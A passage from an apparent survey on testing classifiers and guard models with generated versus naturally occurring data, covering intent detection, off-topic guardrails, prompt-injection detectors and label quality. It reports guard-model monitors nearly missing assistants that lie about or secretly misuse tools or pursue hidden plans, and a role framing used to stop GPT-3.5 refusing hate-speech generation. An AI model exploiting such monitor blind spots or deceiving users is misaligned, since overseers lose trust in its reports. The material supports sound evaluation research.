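People also find near samples hard to write. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that match none of them. Some of the out-of-scope requests came from crowd workers who tried to write a request for a given intent and failed. Workers wrote the others from prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests written to be out of scope were actually out of scope.

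At that rate, people have to write about 1,450 requests to get 1,000 usable ones, and someone who knows all 150 intents has to read all 1,450. A generator's raw output should therefore be compared with a yield of about 69%, rather than with perfect human labels.

The out-of-scope requests, such as "create a contact labeled mom", resemble the supported ones in style and often in topic. A BERT classifier trained with an extra out-of-scope class of 100 examples labelled 96.9% of the supported requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With 250 examples it recognised 59.2%, and the best system in the comparison recognised 66.0%. Larson and colleagues concluded that more out-of-scope training data tends to help but is expensive and difficult to produce.

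### Prompting for near misses

In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024), two of whom had worked on CLINC150, use ChatGPT to write requests that look supported but aren't. They first list the most frequent words in an intent's training requests, leaving out very short and very common ones. They then show ChatGPT the intent's name and five real requests, and ask for a question that contains two of the listed words but has nothing to do with the intent. In one example, the question has to include "hello" and "french" without being about translation.

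When ChatGPT was asked to include only one word, its questions were less like real requests. With three or more, it often left a word out or wrote a request that the system did support.

ChatGPT then checked each question twice, first against the intent it was meant to avoid and then against every intent in the dataset. Finally, the researchers read the remaining questions, discussed unclear cases and dropped any they could not agree on, which left 3,732 questions for five datasets. Crowd workers had earlier received 20 cents for three paraphrases. At the prices Li and colleagues quote, 20 cents would buy about 67,000 tokens of ChatGPT's output. The saving is smaller if the researchers' reading time is counted.

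Three classifiers based on BERT and its relatives gave these questions confident but wrong labels on all five datasets. On CLINC150 and Banking77 (a collection of banking requests), their confidence was substantially higher than on ordinary out-of-scope requests. An evaluator who tested only with those ordinary requests would have overestimated how well a confidence threshold works.

Li and colleagues also added 80% of the generated questions to the training data. On Banking77, BERT's AUROC rose to 0.996 for the remaining generated questions and to 0.989 for ordinary out-of-scope requests. The first figure is weak evidence, since BERT may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's phrasing or the odd constructions ChatGPT used to fit in the two required words. The second is more convincing because crowd workers wrote the ordinary requests, so BERT could not have detected them by ChatGPT's phrasing.

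However, the method is narrow. A question that uses banking words for something else tests whether the classifier relies on keywords, but not whether it can reject a sensible banking request that the system doesn't support, such as the one about leaving savings to a niece.

### Testing before there are any users

Developers need generated samples most before launch, when they have no real requests to collect. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) starts from this problem. Chua, Chan and Khoo worked in Singapore on chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about healthcare policy. Users might ask such a chatbot to write Python code instead.

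Whether a user's prompt $U$ is off-topic depends on the system prompt $S$, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot. The detector learns a function $F(S, U)$ that is 1 if $U$ falls outside those instructions and 0 otherwise. One detector can serve many chatbots because its input includes the system prompt, which defines the topic. This definition fails for a chatbot whose instructions allow any subject.

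GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off-topic. To vary the prompts, the researchers changed the requested subject, style and length and inserted random seed words. They trained two small detectors on a subset of the pairs. The cross-encoder processes the two prompts together, while the bi-encoder processes each one separately and then combines the results.

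On 17,201 held-out pairs, both detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99. A simple comparison of vectors representing the two prompts' meanings reached 0.89 and, at the chosen threshold, found only 42% of the off-topic prompts. Chua and colleagues report that the detectors performed consistently on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models. This makes it unlikely that the detectors had learned only patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing, though they could still have learned patterns common to text from language models.

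The detectors did less well on prompts from JailbreakBench, an outside set of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers paired these requests with random system prompts and treated the harmful ones as off-topic. AUROC fell to 0.80 for the cross-encoder and 0.92 for the bi-encoder. These figures are hard to interpret because a harmless request paired with a random system prompt will usually be off-topic too.

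Three other collections avoid this difficulty because they contain almost only harmful prompts. The cross-encoder flagged 74% to 83% of these prompts, and the bi-encoder flagged 86% to 99%. On the generated pairs, the cross-encoder had slightly higher recall (0.99 against 0.95), so a developer who chose between them using only generated data would have picked the detector that missed more of the outside prompts.

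Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real use may differ significantly from their generated data and suggest retraining once real requests arrive. Later work has tried to make the generated text more realistic from the start. *Fence* (2026) describes a loop in which a discriminator classifies texts as generated or original, and an optimiser uses the results to revise the generator's prompt. The generated texts are then used to train small guardrails, including one for off-topic requests. This method needs some original examples, which a developer may not have before launch. *Backprompting* (2025) presents a way to generate production-like text for guardrails on health advice.

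### Unfamiliar failures and the problem of unknown training data

Developers train released guard models on vast safety datasets, so it is hard for an evaluator to know which kinds of harm are unfamiliar to a given model. A new test set may be OOD for one guard model but not for another, and developers may train the next version on it.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes a fixed training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, from which they left out certain kinds of failure to use as the test. Everyone who uses the benchmark has to start from the same training set, so the held-out failures stay unfamiliar however much safety data other developers collect. The base models may have read about such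 failures in their original training on web text, but Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

The seven test sets cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), insecure code, and five kinds of bad behaviour by an assistant: flattering users to an extreme degree, nudging them towards self-harm, pursuing a hidden malicious plan, lying about the results of software tools, and secretly using tools against the user's interests. The researchers assembled the last five sets themselves, three of them with prompts from an existing dataset. They do not say how they wrote the assistant's responses in these sets, but they used a language model to write the responses in the training set. An audit with an LLM judge found few examples of the held-out failures in the training data.

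They combined the guard model with two OOD detectors. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text. The other takes the guard model's internal representation $h$ of a conversation and calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

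The final score adds a weighted OOD score to the guard model's own. Feng and colleagues set the weight using familiar conversations only, as large as possible without lowering recall on the familiar unsafe ones. This is the recall in percent for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, at a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations:

| Test set | Guard model alone | With both OOD detectors |
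|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Harmful nudging | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Hidden malicious plans | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Lies about tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise in average recall from 39% to 45% (38.8% to 45.7% before rounding). These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the guard model is weaker on unfamiliar failures than the overall averages show, and the detectors help slightly more.

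Most of the gain comes from failures that the guard model already partly recognised. The detectors hardly help with tools and code. In the training data, tool calls always succeed and are labelled "safe", so the guard model seems to have learned that conversations with tool calls are safe. Perplexity misses these failures because only a few words in a long conversation are unusual, and they barely change the average.

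To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, the researchers machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector and 10.9% when combined with perplexity instead. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data, its false alarms fell to 7.6% and average recall was unchanged. A developer can therefore fix the problem with a few examples for a language they have thought of, but other kinds of harmless, unfamiliar text would cause false alarms until someone noticed them.

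Because the training set was restricted, the results are also weaker evidence about released guard models, whose developers use far more varied data. To test how much variety helps, Feng and colleagues trained on six of the held-out failures and tested on the seventh. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on hidden malicious plans, but only from 0.0% to 1.9% on insecure code. On secret use of tools, it rose from 2.8% to 40.7%, partly because the added data included the other kind of tool deception. A released guard model may therefore do considerably better on some unfamiliar failures than MOOD's figures suggest.

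## The case for testing on naturally occurring shift

Supporters of natural tests think generated tests are limited in what they can find because the evaluator has to decide what should change before prompting the generator. Suppose a company moves its film-review classifier to a shopping site. The texts become shorter, the products and spelling change, and complaints become more or less common, all at once and in proportions that nobody chose. An evaluator can ask a generator for short reviews of kettles, but not for a change that hasn't occurred to them. Synthetic tests of image classifiers raised a similar doubt.

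People write things that researchers fail to anticipate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, describe WildTeaming, a 2024 project that searched real conversations with chatbots for jailbreaks. It found thousands of new clusters of tactics, which were substantially more varied than those in earlier synthetic collections.

Generated samples are even more limited as a test for detectors of machine-written text. A detector must also avoid flagging human writing, and a language model cannot produce the unfamiliar human writing needed to test this.

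### Holding out a whole source

To test on natural shift, researchers need several collections of text with labels for the same task. Given datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, they train a classifier $f_{-i}$ on every dataset except $D_i$, test it on $D_i$, and repeat this for each $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{-i},\, D_i)$$

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train a classifier on every dataset except one, $D_i$, and test it on $D_i$. They compare the result with the in-source score, which comes from a classifier whose training data included other texts from $D_i$. The method is called leave-one-domain-out testing when the parts are subjects or genres within one collection.

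Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text on MAGE, a collection of texts from ten domains. When trained on all ten, the detector caught 80.1% of machine-written texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. On domains held out of training, it caught 58.8% on average, ranging from 27.4% to 86.6%.

Those figures overstate how well the detector would perform in deployment, because they assume a new threshold for each domain, while a deployed detector keeps the same one. The detector put the probability of machine authorship at 0.95 or higher for 60.4% of 5,000 human-written texts from held-out domains. Testing on more paraphrases of machine-written text would not have revealed these errors, since they are all on human writing.

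In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to classifiers that flag malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads, such as an email). It is a single-author workshop paper from Zenity, a security company. The benchmark combines 18 datasets and contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier is a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

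In five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the mixed data serves in turn as the test set, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out whole datasets, it reached 0.912. Across four base models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Same source in training | Source held out | Gap in points |
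|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron (emails, all harmless) | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset (political bias, overridden instructions) | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

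All the emails in the Enron row are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. A classifier trained on other Enron emails flags 0.8% of them, and one that wasn't flags 17.4%. A company that installs such a classifier to screen its own mail is using one that hasn't been trained on that company's emails.

The gaps depend partly on which other datasets are in the benchmark. Mosscap is the only one devoted to password extraction, so holding it out removes a kind of attack from the training data as well as a style of writing. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests. Accuracy on the two was 71.1% when one was held out at a time and 44.6% when both were held out. A benchmark with more similar datasets like these would show smaller gaps. Deepset's gap could also be due to chance, since its test set has only 116 prompts.

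The pooled figure of 0.912 depends on comparing scores from 17 classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets), and each classifier's scores may be distributed a little differently between 0 and 1. Some of the fall could therefore come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking. A user with a fixed threshold would get worse results either way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that holds out one dataset at a time to check whether a threshold still works on unseen data.

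### Did the classifiers learn to recognise the dataset?

Fomin suspects that the classifiers learn to recognize which dataset a prompt comes from. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for these eleven, the dataset determines the label. A separate classifier, trained to identify the dataset from Llama's activations, was right 89.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, ideally one per concept.

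So the information was there to exploit. To find out whether the malicious-prompt classifier relied on it, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and looked at how the weight $w_j$ of each autoencoder feature changed. The retention of a feature is its worst case:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 fell below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. Other reasonable cut-offs give from 7 to 28 shortcuts.

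Deleting the 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, although it should have risen if recognising the dataset were only a harmful shortcut. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Fomin concludes that the signals for "which dataset" and "malicious" partly overlap.

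The gap appears to be real. It averages 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so the datasets with only one kind of prompt don't fully explain it. Shortcuts are a plausible but unproven cause.

### How natural the datasets are

Several of these datasets are not text that people wrote for their own reasons. Fomin lists each one's origin, size and type of attack, but not whether a person or a language model wrote the text. Scripts built at least two of them, BIPIA and InjecAgent, by inserting attack instructions into emails, tables, code or the output of software tools. These two supply about 16,000 of the 105,000 prompts. *CourtGuard* (2025) notes that people wrote the attacks in LLMail, but as participants in a prompt-injection challenge. The Enron emails come closest to naturally occurring text, but they contain no attacks.

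In *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, Song, Ojo and Curry (2026) test toxicity classifiers on ToxiGen, a dataset written by a language model, as unfamiliar data. Results like these show how well a classifier transfers between sources, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles human writing or about the advantages of natural text over generated text.

### Which score to compare with

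Song and colleagues also trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews. BERT correctly classified 90.4% of other Amazon reviews, but only 68.5%, 42.7% and 45.0% of the texts in three other sentiment datasets. A classifier based on Llama 2 had the highest accuracy on Amazon reviews (97.2%) and the lowest on one of the other datasets, SemEval (39.2%). These drops may not be due entirely to the shift, because some texts are harder to classify than others.

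Calderon and colleagues gave an example of this problem in 2023. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a drop of 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C. The model from A is therefore 5 points worse on B than a model trained there, but 5 points better on C, so there is no sign that the shift to C hurt it.

Write $SS$ for the score on the source domain, $ST$ for the same model's score on the target domain, and $TT$ for the score of a model trained and tested on the target. There are then two drops:

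$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

The source drop and the target drop differ by $SS - TT$, which measures how much harder the target domain is, not the effect of moving a model between domains. The source drop can also hide a problem. A model trained on C scores 70 on C and 85 on A, which looks like a gain of 15 points, but it is still 5 points below the 90 that a model trained on A would score there.

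Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven language tasks, with more than 14,000 shifts between natural domains. Their sentiment data covered five kinds of Amazon product and airline reviews. RoBERTa-large averaged an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 95.8 in its own domain and 92.8 in the others. This average loss was mild, but the worst single shift had a target drop of 19.8 points. When the task was to identify sentiment towards particular aspects of a product or service, the average fell from 73.3 to 49.4.

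For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 34% when it was judging sentiment. Calderon and colleagues conclude that challenge sets exaggerate how poorly models handle new domains, because the sets are inherently hard and researchers usually report only the source drop. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier.

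Song and colleagues report source drops, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the loss comes from the shift. Fomin's per-dataset gaps are better evidence of this. They are close to target drops, because both scores refer to the same dataset and its difficulty largely cancels out, although the two scores come from different samples of each dataset.

### What changes when the users change

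Benchmarks from different laboratories are still a poor substitute for data from one service whose users change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied such a service through WildChat, a collection of prompts from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. For their framework, LENS, they used about 479,000 English conversations to build 192 pairs of training and test data that differ in time, user group or place.

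For each pair, they fine-tuned one language model on the training data and another, the oracle, on prompts from the same part of WildChat as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model answered each test prompt better. The last column gives MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, which averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat:

| What differs | Pairs | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | MAUVE |
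|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons that the first model lost, not a fall in accuracy. The models also write answers instead of assigning labels, so the losses provide little direct evidence about classifiers.

The user groups had the mildest measured shift but nearly the highest losses, so the size of a shift seems to be a poor predictor of harm. Repeated prompts may partly explain this result, though. Frequent users often sent variations of one template, and an oracle trained on the same group may have seen near-copies of the test prompts.

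How the prompts changed matters more for testing classifiers. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of representative prompts. Later prompts were longer and set out detailed formatting rules, and prompts from different regions differed in their cultural references and their English. In one later prompt, a user asks the model to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. An evaluator who wrote test prompts when the collection began in April 2023 would have had to guess that people would soon use a chatbot this way.

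### The objections to natural test sets

Supporters of generated tests reply that few evaluators can run such a study. LENS took an estimated 1,200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and Seegmiller and Preum say a shortage of real prompts with dates and user information limited them. They also used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations or messages containing personal data, a sensible precaution that removes much of the text a guard model is meant to catch.

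Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs one training run per dataset. This takes minutes with logistic regression, but Fomin warns that it could be impractical for models that take a lot of compute to train. The method also tests a way of training rather than the classifier that will be deployed, which a developer would train on all the data. An evaluator who receives a finished guard model from another company therefore can't use this method, but could still paraphrase a hundred labelled responses and test the model on them.

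Natural tests are also hard to learn from. Enron emails differ from chatbot prompts in layout, length, subject and age, and a developer can't tell from the 17.4% false alarm rate which of these to fix. Researchers can regain some control by choosing their sources carefully. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) has separate tests for a new prompt, a new generator and a new dataset. Its task is to detect machine-written text, so researchers can hold the writer fixed in a way they can't when the texts come from the public.

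Natural data also goes out of date. WildChat's prompts end in May 2024, and people have had more than two years since then to find new uses for chatbots. For detectors of machine-written text, though, newer data can be worse than older data. Shen and colleagues used only peer reviews from before ChatGPT, because reviews from 2023 onwards may contain AI-assisted text and so can't be reliably labelled "human".

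Public test sets can also end up in training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors of prompt injections. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. An earlier comparison of guardrails had relied on BIPIA for its conclusion that PIGuard detects such attacks effectively. Only two of the fifteen detectors came with enough information for an audit, so users of the others cannot rule out the same problem.

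Besides contamination, a reason to distrust a single benchmark is that detectors may rank differently on another. Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between AgentDojo and a second benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The attacks in all three are constructed, so this is not a fair test of natural data, but it does show that an evaluator who replaces a generated test with one outside dataset may learn little about how detectors will rank on the next source. A newly generated sample at least cannot have been in the classifier's training data, although the text it was rewritten from may have been.

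## Whether the generated samples carry the right labels

Annotators read natural text before labeling it, though they sometimes make mistakes. For a generated sample, the evaluator usually takes the label from the original text or the prompt, and nobody checks whether the generator followed its instructions. If the generator didn't, the label may be wrong, and the evaluator may count a classifier's correct answer as an error.

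### How wrong labels look like fragility

Take a task with two labels. Let $a$ be the classifier's true accuracy on the generated samples and $e$ the share of samples with a wrong label, and suppose that the wrong labels are independent of the classifier's errors. The classifier's answer matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed accuracy is

$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

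If the classifier's true accuracy is 90% and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If it also scored 90% on the originals, the evaluator would report a loss of eight points when there was none. Of the 18 apparent errors in every 100 samples, nine would be real and nine would be correct answers with wrong labels. Reading the apparent errors is therefore an efficient way to check the labels, because they are 18% of the samples but include 90% of the wrong labels.

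The apparent loss in accuracy is $e(2a-1)$, so it is largest for the most accurate classifiers. With 10% wrong labels, a classifier with 99% accuracy appears to lose 9.8 points, and one with 60% accuracy appears to lose 2 points. Differences between classifiers also shrink. For example, true accuracies of 95% and 85% would appear as 86% and 78%.

An evaluator who knows $e$ can solve the equation for $a$, but only if the independence assumption holds. Without it, the observed accuracy in the example could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if the classifier classifies every mislabelled text correctly, and 100% if all its errors fall on mislabelled texts. Something like the second case can happen when a classifier relies on keywords. If a rewrite keeps the keywords but changes the meaning, the classifier still predicts the original label, and the evaluator counts that as correct. Wrong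 labels can never lower the observed accuracy by more than their share of the samples.

### How labels go wrong

A paraphrase can change how strongly a text says something. Pinneri and Louizos give several examples, with the safety scores LLaMA Guard 8B assigned before they trained it. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21, while its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. The paraphrase lets authorised people enter. A demand to keep mentally disabled people away from the public became a recommendation to separate them "for their own protection", and the score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. Another paraphrase made the tone harsher. An official-sounding sentence about people having to return to "their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. All three changes count as label flips, but the model was not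 reacting to wording alone in any of them. It was still wrong to pass the recommendation, which remains objectionable.

Generators also add and drop facts. In the earlier example, the longer film review includes a complaint about a dinner scene that wasn't in the original. When a generator turns unsafe instructions into a story, it may leave out the step that made them dangerous, in which case the correct label is "safe".

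Some generators refuse to write the sample. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, used GPT-3.5 to write new messages for the tests in HateCheck. They told the model that it was a crowd worker on a hate speech research project so that it would not reject the request. Llama 2, which they also tried, tended not to write anything related to hate speech. If a script saves a refusal with the label "hateful", a classifier that correctly calls it harmless is marked wrong. Refusals affect mainly the harmful class, so they lower the measured recall but not the false alarm rate. A classifier that catches 90% of hateful messages would appear to catch 81% if a tenth of the samples labeled "hateful" were refusals.

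A language model can add a negation to a request without changing the request's intent. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, tested intent encoders, which turn a user's request into a vector so that a system can match it to an intent. They needed requests that reject an intent, such as "I don't want to order a drink." GPT-4 negated "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta", which belongs to the intent "carry on", as "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", but the user is still asking about carry-on luggage. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote several negated intents by hand for each original intent, then had GPT-4 edit each request to match one of them, with six worked examples in the prompt.

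### Having people label a sample again

The most reliable check is to have people label a random sample of the generated texts. They should not see the original text or the intended label, as in *Know Thy Judge*, because a label they have already seen may influence them. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If annotators find 5 wrong labels in 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of wrong labels is about 2% to 11%. Errors in that range would make a classifier with 90% accuracy appear to lose between two and nine points.

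Zhang and colleagues had eight annotators from their own team check whether 180 requests conveyed a given intent. A third of the requests were original, a third were negated, and a third only implied the intent (such as "I am hungry" for ordering food). Each request needed three answers, and the majority answer was used. All 59 originals with enough answers conveyed the intent. Of the 59 negations, 9 (15%) still conveyed it when they should not have. Of the 59 implied requests, 7 failed to convey it. All three annotators agreed on 79.1% of the requests.

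Zhang and colleagues describe both generated sets as faithful, which is generous for an error rate of 15%. Their main finding still holds. In their strictest test, an encoder succeeds if it places the original closer to the implied request than to the negated one, and the best encoder succeeded 3.9% of the time. Even if the faulty implied requests and faulty negations never occurred in the same case, about 73% of the cases would be sound, so wrong labels cannot explain such a low success rate.

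Agreement between annotators also needs reporting, because a majority vote always produces an answer, even when people are guessing. The usual measure for three or more annotators is Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is how often two annotators agree on average, and $\bar P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Jin and colleagues asked crowd workers two questions about 951 messages, with three workers per message. The first was whether the message was hateful, and all three workers agreed in 72.3% of cases (kappa 0.63). The second was whether it fitted the HateCheck test it was written for, and all three agreed in 49.3% of cases (kappa 0.05). These figures imply that two workers agreed on the second question about 66% of the time, compared with 64% by chance. The majority vote found that 77% of the messages fitted their test, but with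 agreement so close to chance, this is almost no evidence that they did. Jin and colleagues suspected that workers had hurried through the guidelines, and asked one expert to repeat the task.

### Checking every sample with an entailment model

People can read a few hundred samples to check their labels, but a generated test may have thousands. An evaluator can automate the check with an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The evaluator gives the model a generated text and a statement that should be true if the label is right, such as "That text contains hate speech", and discards the text if the model predicts that the statement doesn't follow.

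Jin and colleagues built their whole filter this way. They covered 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests, leaving out those on unusual spellings, and generated about 40 messages for each test and target group. They then wrote statements for each test and rules for combining the results. One test, for example, needs harmless messages that negate a hateful statement. The entailment model first checks that the message contains a negation. A script then deletes the negating words, and the model checks that what remains is hateful towards the group. In another test, the hate appears only in a later sentence, so the script removes the first sentence before the check.

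The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 candidates, or 81% (the counts by target group add up to 4,728). It kept 91% of the messages about Black people but 74% of those about women, so it changed the balance between groups. It most often rejected messages written for the tests involving negation, neutral statements, harmless words that resemble slurs, and hate spread over several clauses or sentences.

The filter did little to improve label accuracy. Human annotators agreed with the intended label for 91.48% of the messages before filtering and 92.65% after. These percentages imply that roughly 81 of the 951 original messages had a wrong label, and that the filter removed about 26 of those among the roughly 200 messages it discarded. Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 18 wrongly labeled messages. The filter was better at its other purpose, ensuring that each message fits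 its test, for which the expert's rating rose from 83.28% to 88.57%.

Some of the remaining errors come from how the label is defined. In one test, HateCheck labels abuse of groups without special protection, such as professions, as non-hateful. For this test, GPT-3.5 generated a message calling for all heterosexuals to be eradicated. A classifier that flags it is marked wrong, though the message would count as hate speech under many moderation policies.

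Wrong labels are too rare to explain the largest differences that Jin and colleagues found. HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, scored as much as 30 points lower on three of the new tests than on the matching HateCheck tests. At least 30% of the labels in those tests would have to be wrong to account for that, but people who checked filtered messages found about 7% mislabeled. Wrong labels could still plausibly explain differences of a few points.

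### Filtering with an LLM judge

An LLM judge is more flexible than an entailment model because the evaluator can ask it anything, for example whether a rewritten review still gives the same verdict. Its errors are of two kinds. Let $v$ be the share of generated samples that are valid, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of valid samples it accepts) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of invalid samples it rejects). Then

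$$\text{share kept} = v q_1 + (1-v)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{valid share of those kept} = \frac{v q_1}{v q_1 + (1-v)(1-q_0)}$$

Suppose 85% of the samples are valid, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It correctly accepts 80.75% of all samples and wrongly accepts 3%, so 83.75% pass and 96.4% of those are valid. If every invalid sample has a wrong label, a classifier with 90% true accuracy would appear to score 78% without the filter and 87.1% with it. These results depend heavily on the generator. If only half of its samples were valid, the same judge would leave a set that is 82.6% valid. Filters can also remove valid but hard samples, which makes the test easier.

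The share that passes is not the share that is valid, but an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can convert one into the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that researchers developed in the 1970s for imperfect tests. If $\hat p$ is the share that passes, the estimated valid share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

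In the example, this gives 0.6375 / 0.75, or 85%, as it should. The formula requires $q_0 + q_1$ to be greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. The formula estimates how many samples are invalid but doesn't identify them.

The evaluator has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from calibration data, which are samples that both people and the judge have labelled. The formula still works if the calibration data and test data contain different shares of valid samples, because sensitivity is measured only on valid samples and specificity only on invalid ones. Several rival methods give wrong answers when the shares differ. For instance, one method measures the share of accepted calibration samples that are valid. If half the calibration samples are valid, this gives 82.6%, but the right answer for the test data is 96.4%.

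However, the formula fails if the judge makes different errors on the calibration data than on the test data, which could easily happen with generated samples. When 15% of samples are invalid, people have to read about 670 of them to find 100 invalid ones, so an evaluator might instead create invalid samples by pairing texts at random. A judge might reject 95% of those but only 60% of real failures, such as a softened tone. If 86.75% of the test samples then pass, the formula gives a valid share of 90.8% instead of the true 85%. The evaluator would conclude that 99.5% of the kept samples are valid, when only 93.1% are.

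A judge's error rates can change when the test texts differ from the calibration texts. Lee and colleagues assume that the rates stay the same because evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges that had agreed closely with humans in earlier validation often did little better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks. Calibration samples should therefore come from the same generator, prompt and seed collection as the test samples.

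An evaluator who only wants to know what share of the samples is valid may not need a judge. In the example, 1,000 judged samples and a calibration set of 100 valid and 100 invalid ones give a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points, while having people label 200 random samples gives 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues similarly tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot responses, and found that none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge is still useful for deciding which samples to discard.

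### When the same model writes and checks

*Guarding the Meaning* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a filter worked. The same small model, Qwen 1.5, wrote and filtered the paper's paraphrases. To test how well it judges meaning, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark in which people rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. They report in the main text that the judge reached over 90% precision on high-similarity pairs. In the appendix, where pairs rated 4 or higher count as equivalent, precision is 64.12% and recall is 57.10%. Precision exceeds 90% only if the judge must be at least 98% sure that a pair is equivalent, and recall is then 6.51%.

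Precision depends on how many of the pairs are equivalent to begin with, and in STS-B only about a quarter are. The judge's 64% precision there therefore doesn't mean that 36% of the paraphrases changed the meaning. The published counts imply a specificity of 89.6%. If 85% of Qwen's paraphrases were valid and the judge had the same error rates on them, about 97% of those it kept would be valid.

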